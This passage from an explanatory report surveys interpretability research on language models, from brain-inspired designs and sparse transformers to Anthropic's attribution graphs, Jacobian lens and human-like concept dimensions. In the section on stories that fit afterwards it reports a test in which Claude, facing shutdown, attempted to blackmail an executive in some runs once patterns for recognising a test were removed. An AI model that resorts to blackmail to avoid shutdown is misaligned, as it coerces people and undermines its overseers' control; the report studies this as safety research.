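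### The version that Pathway trained

The program that runs differs slightly from the biological description. Graphics chips handle irregular networks of connections badly, so Kosowski and colleagues trained a simplified version that suits them. They estimate that this made training and analysis between 100 and 100,000 times more efficient than with designs they could train only on ordinary processors. In the simplified version, all neurons contribute to a broadcast of 256 numbers, which every neuron receives and responds to in its own way, instead of sending signals along individual connections. Backpropagation sets the fixed weights, as in other deep networks, so only the short-term memory is Hebbian.

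A person can still calculate how strongly any neuron affects any other by combining the numbers the first uses to send with those the second uses to receive. Kosowski and colleagues did this for 8,192 neurons in a model with 24 million parameters. Most of the strengths they calculated for the 67 million possible connections look like random noise. They kept the strongest 46,820 connections, which joined the neurons into clusters that nobody had designed, with more connections inside each cluster than chance would predict.

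The weak connections still have an effect when the model runs. The cut-off was a strength of 1.2, and a hundred connections of strength 0.05 that push in the same direction would outweigh four at the cut-off. Someone who reads only the strong connections could therefore miss much of the reason for a neuron's activity. The clusters also have no labels, so an analyst would have to study each one to find out what it does.

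The program stores a compressed version of the synapses rather than each one individually, and Kosowski and colleagues reconstruct a synapse from a record of the neurons' activity. They list "direct explainability of model state" among the model's advantages, but this reconstruction is post-hoc analysis.

### The currency synapse

Kosowski and colleagues trained a model with about 38 million parameters on European Parliament debates, with translations between English and Spanish, French or Portuguese. In part of the fifth layer, they searched for synapses whose strength distinguished sentences about a concept from other sentences. They present two, one for currencies and one for countries. Both strengthened abruptly after relevant words, and the currency synapse responded to both "British Pound" and the French "livre sterling".

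This model has 49,152 neurons, and so about 2.4 billion possible synapses in each layer. With that many to search, one could easily find a synapse that matches a few sentences by coincidence. The researchers therefore tested the currency synapse on new sentences written by ChatGPT, 50 about European currencies and 50 about European politics with no mention of currencies. For a random sentence from each set, the synapse is stronger for the currency sentence about 95% of the time, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

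But a synapse that responds to economics in general would probably pass the same test. Sentences about wages, trade and budgets that name no currency would have made a stricter comparison. The researchers ran no such test on the country synapse. Two examples also cannot show what proportion of synapses a person could read, because the researchers found them by searching for readable ones. Estimating that proportion would require a random sample of active synapses. Kosowski and colleagues note evidence that ordinary transformers also contain neurons for single concepts, so finding a few such units doesn't distinguish Dragon Hatchling from them.

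The test also recorded the synapse without changing its strength. If the synapse holds the model's memory that the text is about money, then strengthening it should make the model more likely to translate an ambiguous word like the English "change" into French as *monnaie* (coins) than as *changement* (alteration). An engineer could test this by working out the equivalent adjustment to the compressed memory.

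The closest thing to such an experiment involved merging two models. Kosowski and colleagues trained a model to translate between English and Spanish, then trained one copy further on French and another on Portuguese. They put the neurons of both copies side by side in a single model, averaged the few remaining parameters, and tested it without more training. If neurons in this design have fairly separate functions, the merged model should be able to do what each copy could.

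It could do about half of this. The table gives the models' prediction errors, where lower is better.

| Translation | Copy trained on that language | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| French to English | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Portuguese to English | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| English to French | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| English to Portuguese | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The merged model still translated well into English, but when it translated from English, it mixed French, Portuguese and Spanish in the same sentence. Even so, its error when translating from English was much lower than the original model's error of 2.21 for English to French. The design therefore seems to be somewhat modular. But the researchers could merge the models without knowing what any neuron did, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can understand the models.

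Dragon Hatchling's readability does not seem to have reduced its performance much. On a translation task, a slightly modified version matched transformers modeled on OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at sizes from 25 million to 800 million parameters. The researchers tested the currency synapse only in the 38-million-parameter model, so their results don't show whether single synapses stay readable as the model grows. All of this evidence comes from Pathway's own researchers, who have published their code.

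### Keeping connections short

Brain-Inspired Modular Training, introduced by Liu, Gan and Tegmark in 2023, penalises long connections, imitating the brain's tendency to keep its wiring short. The method gives each neuron a position, so every connection has a length. In the simplest version, the penalty on a connection is its strength multiplied by its length. If two neurons could supply the same signal to a third, one from a distance of 1 and the other from a distance of 5, using the nearer one would incur a fifth of the penalty. Training therefore tends to put neurons that work together close to each other, and a person can see the groups in a diagram of the network.

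A long fibre in a brain takes up space and uses energy, but Seet and colleagues point out that the neurons' positions in the simulated network are arbitrary and exist only for bookkeeping. Moving all the neurons to new positions after training would not change the network's outputs. The layout helps people find the groups, but it does not explain what those groups do.

The penalty also discourages connections of any length, so some of the gain in interpretability that the developers reported may come from having fewer connections rather than shorter ones. One could check this by training the same network with an equal penalty on every connection. If the result were just as easy to interpret, the brain-like layout would have contributed little beyond making the network's diagram tidier. It is also unclear whether the method would work for language.

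### OpenAI's sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested the effect of fewer connections much more directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each part of the network after each training step. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

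The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text in a program with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average activity. The circuit had to reach an error that corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones in ordinary, dense transformers that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit sharply reduced performance on the task.

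The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely, with 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that carry signals between them) and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. If that value is negative, the model predicts a single mark.

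If this explanation is right, changing the second neuron from negative to positive should make the model close the text with a double mark. Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of the nodes with experiments of this kind. The main parts of the circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, nine of which the circuit uses. In a dense transformer with 2,048 channels, a single neuron would have 4,096 connections, so tracing a signal by hand would be far harder.

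When a Python program contains a list inside another list, the model has to close two brackets instead of one. Gao and colleagues found a second circuit that handles this. The model marks each opening bracket and averages these marks over all the text so far, and a later attention head uses a high average to detect a nested list.

Understanding this method makes it possible to predict how it will fail. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens with the same two brackets, the average falls to 0.1, and the model should mistake it for a simple list. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake. The researchers tested both cases, and the complete model made both mistakes. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability,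 which suggests that those models may use a similar method.

These predictions are much stronger evidence of understanding than the correlation between the currency synapse and sentences about money. The researchers used an account of the mechanism to predict mistakes few would have expected, and then observed them.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the comparison from circuits to single weights. It tests OpenAI's sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models. This matters because Gao and colleagues had looked closely at only three circuits, which they chose because they seemed simple.

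### What the sparse models cost

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models made with OpenAI's method need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They think better software could reduce the difference, but that these networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They therefore do not expect anyone to build a leading language model this way.

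If researchers set more of the model's weights to zero without changing the total number, the circuits get smaller but the model predicts code less well. If they add neurons and keep the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits get smaller and the predictions improve. This happens partly because each neuron has fewer connections. Ten million connections shared among 100,000 neurons average 100 each, but shared among a million neurons they average ten. In the liquid driving networks, by contrast, adding neurons made the average neuron harder to interpret.

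This result is encouraging because it means larger networks are not always harder to read. But a more capable model eventually needs more connections too, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger, as one would expect if Lillicrap and Kording are right that most of the complexity comes from what a network has learned about the world.

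The circuits were also harder to trace for more difficult tasks. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task to guide them. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, although the tasks were only choices between two ways to continue a line of code. The researchers also think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

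One way around this inefficiency is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense model, with mappings between their internal states at each layer. They changed a sparse model's representation of the opening quotation mark from double to single, and mapped that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

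### Sparsity with and without biology

The two language models are sparse in different ways. Dragon Hatchling has sparse activity, but almost every neuron can affect almost every other through the shared broadcast. OpenAI's models have sparse connections, and about a quarter of their units are active at a time. An analyst can ignore a missing connection in OpenAI's models with complete confidence, but can safely ignore the weak connections in Dragon Hatchling only if their combined effect is unimportant.

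Gao and colleagues also measured how sparse connections and sparse activity interact. Some sparsity of activity improved the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but too much worsened it. Making the connections sparser also made activity in the network's main channels sparser, although nothing required it to. Sparse activity can therefore arise in a transformer with no biological parts.

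Kosowski and colleagues give a similar explanation for Dragon Hatchling. They say the currency synapse is selective because the neurons' activity is sparse, and they attribute the sparsity largely to design choices such as the very large number of neurons and the rule that sets negative activity to zero. ARC's tiny networks use the same rule, and nobody claims they resemble a brain. The Hebbian memory is also a version of linear attention, a simplified form of the transformer's attention that engineers had already used in language models. A person could describe the whole program without mentioning synapses, and it would be no easier or harder to interpret.

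The best argument for biology is that it led Pathway's researchers to combine these elements, and the combination performs well without the enormous amount of compute that OpenAI's method needs. That would be an advantage if Dragon Hatchling turned out to be as interpretable as OpenAI's models. Researchers could test this by giving it the same 20 coding tasks and comparing its smallest circuits with those of a sparse and a dense transformer. To date, OpenAI's models have shown far more interpretability, although Dragon Hatchling has performed better for the compute it uses.

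Adding more biology does not necessarily make a network easier to interpret. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) introduces a learning rule closer to the brain's than anything in Dragon Hatchling. Most layers use a Hebbian rule in which a connection learns only from the part of its input that the layer does not already account for. If an input has strength 1 and the layer already accounts for 0.9 of it, the connection grows only a tenth as much as it would if the layer accounted for none. This encourages neurons to learn different things, which might well make them easier to tell apart.

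The rule produces sparse connections whose strengths are distributed as in the cortex, with many weak connections and a few strong ones. The networks also obey Dale's law, under which a neuron either excites all the cells it connects to or inhibits them all. Inoue and colleagues say that these properties appear without explicit enforcement. But in the main version of their method, the program sets every negative weight to zero after each update, so no neuron can inhibit another and the network must obey Dale's law.

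Inoue and colleagues tested the rule on pictures of handwritten digits and small photographs. In the simplest networks, it was slightly less accurate than backpropagation, but they report that it performed better on deliberately misleading images and with few training examples. These benefits concern performance. They also call the resulting representations biologically plausible, but that doesn't guarantee that a person can understand them.

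Their method also shows why a language model with a fully brain-like learning rule would be difficult to build. The final layer learns partly by making small random changes to its weights and favouring those that reduce the error. A brain might plausibly learn this way without backpropagation, but the search becomes very slow when there are many weights. Inoue and colleagues therefore use it only in the final layer, which has ten neurons in their main experiments. Dragon Hatchling avoids the problem by using backpropagation.

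OpenAI's results support one part of Seet and colleagues' proposal for brain-like hardware, because limiting the connections between nodes made the models easier to interpret. They don't support the other part, which is to make each node do more. OpenAI's sparse models used the same simple neurons as other transformers and improved when they had more of them. With more complicated nodes, some of the difficulty of interpreting the network might instead lie within the nodes. Seet and colleagues recognise this risk and would penalise complicated interactions within a node.

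They have a stronger point about how hardware influences design. Pathway's researchers gave up individual connections because graphics chips handle them badly, and OpenAI's sparse models need a lot of computing time partly for the same reason. A chip built for sparse networks might make both designs more efficient. Seet and colleagues think it would be naive to expect companies to adopt such chips for interpretability alone, so the chips would also have to save energy. Even then, they expect localised machines to remain competitive only on smaller datasets, whereas language models learn from very large ones.

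## A standard language model opened with tools made for it

Gao and colleagues made their language models easier to interpret by changing how they trained them. Researchers at Anthropic have instead built tools to study the company's ordinary commercial models, which nobody designed to resemble a brain or to be easy to interpret. The claim that brain-like AI is more interpretable needs to be compared with their results.

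### Advantages over a neuroscientist

Anyone with a network's files can read every weight and record the activity of every unit on any text. Running the same text twice produces the same internal activity, so if they change one number and the output changes, the first change must have caused the second. They can also change thousands of numbers at once and restore them afterwards.

Neuroscientists have none of these advantages in full. Randi and colleagues, for example, could not count on a worm to respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice.

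Complete access did not help Jonas and Kording much with the microprocessor, so an investigator also needs suitable tools. Anthropic's researchers built their tools for networks that store features in superposition. Access also requires a model's weights, and Anthropic does not publish Claude's, so outsiders mostly have to test its findings on other models.

### Separating the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate features that share the same neurons. It re-expresses one layer's activity as a much longer list of features, most of them at zero, and then rebuilds the original activity from that list. Training penalises rebuilding errors and high feature activity.

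Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has learned three features. One unit of feature A adds (1, 0) to the neurons' activity, B adds (0, 1) and C adds (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons are at 3 and 4, the autoencoder could rebuild this from 3 units of A and 4 of B, or from 5 units of C. Both reconstructions are exact, but the first uses 7 units and the second uses 5, so training favours C. A researcher then collects the texts in which C is most active. If they are all about Texas, the researcher labels the feature "Texas". Neither neuron alone would have revealed this, because the first also responds to A and the second to B.

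*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied a closely related method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Its tool, a cross-layer transcoder, predicts the output of the model's neurons instead of reconstructing its own input. The transcoder's 30 million features can therefore replace the neurons when researchers trace a calculation.

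### From Dallas to Austin

The researchers gave the model the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. To find out, Lindsey's team built an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer:

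1. They ran the text with the transcoder's features in place of the model's neurons. The features never reproduce the neurons' output exactly, so the team added the difference back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copied the model's attention patterns from the original run without explaining them.
2. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. For example, a feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 0.3 to another feature contributes 0.6 to it.
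3. They removed the features and connections that had little effect on the answer.
4. They labelled the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and grouped similar ones by hand.

In the finished graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital and lead to "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

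The graph describes the substitute model built from features, so the researchers tested the graph by changing the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

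To test the middle step, they first ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as forcing the carry wheel in the cash register, and it worked on a model that wasn't built to have a readable middle step.

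However, some agreement between a graph and an experiment is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold the changed activity fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects on features before that layer will match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers, which the method cannot guarantee.

### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that their published cases are successes and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph applies to only one prompt, because the attention patterns and error nodes differ between texts, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuit for quotation marks covers a whole task.

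A quarter is still a lot for a commercial model that wasn't designed to be readable, and some of the results surprised the researchers. When they asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose its rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a line that led naturally to "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed these features, or the model may not have planned ahead.

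A trained analyst can usually get the overall picture from a good graph in one or two hours, though checking it takes longer. Such graphs are more useful for generating explanations than for ruling things out. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous calculation, so not finding one should only slightly reduce an auditor's concern.

### Words the model is ready to say

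Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used an idea from neuroscience to look for a kind of representation that would be readable across many prompts. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing stays within specialised systems such as vision and movement, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all of these systems can use it. People can report and reason with the information in this workspace. The researchers began by searching Claude for representations that it could put into words.

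Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what an internal state tends to make the model say. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, h, for each token. A small change to h passes through the remaining layers and makes some words more likely and others less. The researchers calculated this effect in 1,000 texts, including the effect on words further on in the text. They averaged the results into one table, J, for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for each word is

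scores = W × J × h

where W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into words.

The averaging separates words the model is generally primed to output from coincidences. In a single text about spiders, many patterns of activity might happen to make "eight" more likely, but a pattern scores high for "eight" only if it tends to have that effect across many texts.

When Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it outputs only the answer, 49. The lens shows 21 in the middle layers, then 42 and finally 49, in the order the calculation requires. The researchers call the part of the model's activity that can be built from a few of these word patterns the J-space. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activity.

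### Swapping a spider for an ant

To test whether the model uses these words, Gurnee and colleagues asked it how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's activity without changing anything else, and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The method was therefore no less reliable in the two larger models than in Haiku, the smallest. That is encouraging for interpreting large models, although three models from one company are a small sample.

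In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals worked in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number. If swapping the animals had worked only because the pattern for "spider" contains a little of the pattern for "8", both swaps should have worked in the same layers.

The researchers also found representations of the middle steps without using the lens, and divided each into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping only the inside part, which usually explained 10–15% of the representation's variance, changed the answer to the predicted one in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28%, and the share fell to 6% when the researchers prevented that part from affecting the J-space. The model therefore does much of this reasoning through a small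 part of its activity that people can read as words.

But the model does not need the J-space for everything. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
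| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these kinds of task, but only the first three answers depended on it, so an auditor who sees a word in the lens cannot assume that the model is using it for the task at hand. The model may also have information that the lens doesn't show. For example, Claude tracks the number of characters in a line so it can break lines at the right width, but the lens shows no number unless someone asks a question that requires it.

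The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists words without showing how they relate, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, and they do not think monitoring it would be enough to catch every harmful plan.

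### A brain-like structure that nobody designed

A transformer has no built-in workspace and no separate specialist systems for a workspace to connect, and Anthropic did not train Claude to develop either. The researchers found the J-space even in a model that had only learned to predict text. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) argue in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the J-space appeared because it is useful for flexible planning. They helped develop the neuroscientific version of the workspace theory, so they know what it predicts, but they also have an interest in seeing it confirmed.

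Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gives a more ordinary explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" before the text shows whether anyone will ask about his sport. Many parts of the model may later use that fact, and many other names can also lead the model to retrieve "basketball", so it is efficient for all these parts to represent "basketball" with the same pattern, just as programmers give different parts of a program a common interface.

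The workspace is one of the most readable parts of an ordinary model and resembles something that neuroscientists propose for the brain, but this is weak evidence for the brain-like programmes because the link to words is what makes its patterns readable. Gurnee and colleagues searched for patterns that correspond to words, so they were bound to find something that people could at least partly read. They discovered that the model also reasons with those patterns. They suggest that the link to words exists because a language model can act only by producing words. A living brain's workspace comes with no table matching its patterns to words. Exchanging its contents, as Gurnee and colleagues did in Claude, "remains a dream for neuroscientists", according to Dehaene and Naccache.

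The resemblance is also mostly functional. The theory assigns this job in the brain to specialised neurons with long fibres, and loops of activity keep a thought going. Claude's workspace consists of patterns across ordinary units that also carry other information, and activity passes through the layers in one direction. Copying the brain's neurons and loops would therefore add features that Claude's workspace lacks.

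Neuroscience did help the researchers decide what to look for. Workspace theory predicts "ignition", a sudden jump in which one interpretation enters the workspace and others do not. Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test for this in their first draft, and the Anthropic team later added a similar one. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", the team gave the model an input partway between the names of two countries. The model's activity reflected the mixture in early layers, then switched sharply to one country or the other from a little over a third of the way through the model. The theory helped the researchers analyse a finished network, and it would have been just as useful if the network's designers had not known about it.

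In the same set of responses, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues consider the case for a global workspace inconclusive. Their doubt matters a great deal for debates about machine consciousness but much less for interpretability, because changing "spider" to "ant" would still change the model's answer even if the theory were wrong about brains.

### Partial replication

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models, so Nanda's attempt to repeat the experiments is important. He and two junior researchers built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. They confirmed some findings, including that the model represents ideas in a form shared between languages. Their experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because Qwen is less capable or because the researchers made mistakes.

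The questions with a hidden middle step gave an ambiguous result. In Qwen, exchanging the final answers always worked better than exchanging the middle steps. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If a model stores France and Paris as variations on an idea of "Frenchness", it can get from champagne to Paris without first identifying the country. Changing "France" would then affect the answer even though the model never took the middle step. Nanda still thinks there is overwhelming evidence that models have a working memory of roughly the kind Anthropic describes.

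The lens also takes little data and computing to build. Nanda used only 25 texts to build his, and a rough version for a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight high-end chips. A developer can therefore get some interpretability from an existing model with far less computing than it would take to train a sparse model like OpenAI's, though the explanations are less complete.

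### Simple features stand out

Even a good tool may give a distorted picture of what a network does. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a small network learned to detect two features in a string of binary digits. One feature was easy, the kind a network can detect with a weighted sum, such as whether the first digit is 1. The other was hard, the kind that takes more steps, such as whether two digits differ. The network learned both perfectly and needed both equally for its task.

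In the layer just before the output, however, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Many standard methods treat variance as a sign of importance, so an analyst using them would see the easy feature clearly and could miss the hard one. Comparisons between networks can be misleading for the same reason. Some networks trained only on hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy ones.

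Lampinen and colleagues found that networks tend to learn easy features first, which gives those features a larger share of the activity. Hard features can also be represented in several incompatible ways. For example, a network can use different sets of boundaries to tell whether two digits differ, and it can spread the result thinly over many units.

This probably affects sparse autoencoders too, since they are trained to reduce the error in their reconstruction of a model's activity. Leaving out a feature with 5% of the variance increases this error much less than leaving out one with 50%, even if the model needs both. The Jacobian lens partly avoids the problem because it selects patterns by their effect on words, which is how it found a small part of Claude's activity with a large effect on reasoning. But it favours ideas that have a one-word name, and a harmful calculation may not have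 one.

### Stories that fit afterwards

The lens also produces so many words that it is easy to find some that seem to support a suspicion. Reading it at 25 layers for each token of a 1,000-token conversation produces 25,000 ranked lists of words. Someone who suspects deception and searches these lists for words like "fake" or "secret" may well find some, whatever the model was doing.

Interventions can also be ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It did not blackmail the executive in any of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space. After that, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They concluded that recognising the test had helped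 prevent blackmail.

Nanda is less sure, because removing these patterns also makes the model less likely to write that it is being tested, and what it writes affects what it does next. Its behaviour might therefore have changed because its written reasoning changed, whether or not it had recognised the test without saying so. He expects some of the effect to be real, because the model never attempted blackmail with the patterns intact, even when it did not mention a test.

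To guard against such stories, researchers now try to test their explanations in ways that could prove them wrong. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before measuring the effects of each intervention. In several of their experiments, Gurnee's team compared their changes with random changes of the same size and checked whether the rest of the model's activity could produce the same result. These tests are stricter than finding a correlation between a liquid neuron's activity and the road, and few of the brain-like systems have been tested as strictly.

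As of 2026, researchers still have not agreed on how much of a model an explanation must cover or how often its predictions must succeed. Passing an intervention test is not always enough, since Méloux and colleagues found two different algorithms that both passed one perfectly on the same tiny network. Nanda would use the lens early in an investigation to suggest what might be happening, and treat its readings as some evidence but not proof. He would like more data on how often it gives false positives, and better methods for checking its suggestions.

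## Whether models that judge similarity as people do have readable concepts

When an analyst labels a pattern in Claude "spider", the label helps only if the model's concept is close enough to the human one. A close match should be most likely in a model that judges similarity as people do. Researchers call the degree of this agreement representational alignment, and they can measure it and train models to improve it. But a model that agrees with people fairly often can still have concepts that human words describe badly. People have also apparently learned concepts from a chess program that never saw a human game.

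### The odd-one-out task

In the usual test, people look at three objects and choose the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), which introduced a method for analysing these choices, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. The third object gives people a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) notes that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

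A public dataset called THINGS contains 4.7 million such choices, made by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. People often disagree, so even an ideal model could match only about two-thirds of individual choices, while guessing would match one-third.

To find out what the choices depend on, a program gives each object a list of numbers, called an embedding, with one number for each of 150 unnamed dimensions. It calculates the similarity of two objects by multiplying their numbers on each dimension and adding up the products. It then adjusts the numbers to make the choices people made as probable as possible. No number may be negative, and the program pushes most of them towards zero. It also drops any dimension that matters for fewer than five objects. Researchers name each remaining dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it, and call it "animal" if those objects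 are all animals.

Suppose the program has found two dimensions, which researchers have named "food" and "red":

| Object | Food | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 1 |
| Milk | 2 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 2 |

The similarity of the tomato and the milk is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4. For the tomato and the fire engine it is 2, and for the milk and the fire engine it is 0. The probability that someone pairs two objects is proportional to e raised to the power of their similarity, so someone pairs the tomato with the milk, leaving the fire engine as the odd one out, 87% of the time.

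The embedding also shows that the choice depends on the food dimension. Without that dimension, the three similarities would be 0, 2 and 0, and the fire engine would be the odd one out only 11% of the time.

### The same choices from different numbers

A network could make exactly the same choices using dimensions that nobody could name. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees changes the tomato's numbers to 2.1 and −0.7, the milk's to 1.4 and −1.4, and the fire engine's to 1.4 and 1.4. Apart from rounding, every similarity stays the same. But the first number now mixes food with redness, and the second is high for things that are red and inedible. The rule against negative numbers excludes this version, which helps explain why people can name the dimensions the program finds.

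It is therefore important to separate three things that a human-like model might have:

- Agreement in judgements means that the model picks the same odd one out as people do.
- Agreement in internal code means that the model represents the objects along the same dimensions as people, and so makes the choice for the same reason.
- A readable concept is one that a person can name and use to predict what the model will do in new cases.

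In the example with the turned axes, the model's similarity judgements agree perfectly with people's, but neither of its two units on its own represents "food" or "red".

### Nameable dimensions in multimodal models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from language models, some of which also accept images. Researchers can put the question to these multimodal models almost as they would to a person. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), for example, the prompt contains three images and instructions to ignore the backgrounds and answer A, B or C.

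Du's team derived embeddings with 66 dimensions from the models' answers about 1,854 objects. They found that the dimensions were stable and interpretable and predicted the models' choices. The embeddings also corresponded closely to activity in several regions of the human brain, including some that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places. The team concluded that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical.

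This is good evidence that people can describe the models' judgements in familiar terms. It is weaker evidence about how the models work internally, because the program fitted the dimensions to the models' answers. A "food" dimension shows that a model answers as if it rated objects on a scale of how food-like they are. To show that the model contains such a scale, a researcher would have to find it in the model's activity, change it and predict how the answers would change.

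The agreement also has limits. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested concepts derived from language models on the THINGS choices, and their accuracy stayed below the ceiling set by disagreement among people. Xu, Peng and colleagues, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared about 4,442 word concepts in people and models. As their title indicates, models without sensory experience did not recover the features of concepts that involve sensing and moving. Consistent with this, Xinhua (2025) reported that in Du's work, multimodal models matched human patterns of choice better than other models did.

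### An "animal" dimension that includes cages

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the same method to VGG-16, an older network that classifies photographs. They recorded activity in the layer just before the output for 24,102 images of the THINGS objects. In each of 20 million triplets, they found the two images with the most similar activity and treated the third as the odd one out. The method found 70 dimensions in these choices, compared with 68 in the human ones.

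Many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to name, and twelve people suggested labels such as "food-related", "round" and "green". The researchers then checked the dimensions by mapping which parts of an image raised a dimension's score, generating images that scored as high as possible, and changing the colour, shape or background of existing images. The results largely supported the labels, which might reasonably have satisfied an auditor.

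A direct comparison with the human dimensions was less reassuring. Overall, the similarities in the human and network embeddings had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, but some well-matched dimensions still differed in meaning. One seemed to represent animals, but the network gave some animals very low scores on it and gave high scores to cages, mesh and natural objects. Another seemed to represent string but included things that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

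Someone who trusted the label "animal" would therefore make the wrong prediction about a picture of a cage. The network may have learned this mixture because cages and foliage often appear in photographs of animals. Labels for sparse autoencoder features can mislead in the same way if researchers check only the highest-scoring examples.

The network also tended to rely more on appearance than people did. Most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is or what it is for, while more of the network's dimensions concerned how it looks or mixed the two. Raters found the same bias in four other networks. It was smaller in CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, so newer multimodal models may well be closer to people.

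To see whether this affected choices, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time from each embedding for 10 million triplets. People and the network often made the same choice for the same reason, but in a sizeable fraction of cases their reasons were very different. For example, a person might pair a tomato with a strawberry because both are food, while the network pairs them because both are red. The difference would show only with something like an unripe strawberry, which is food but isn't red.

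### Training models towards human judgements

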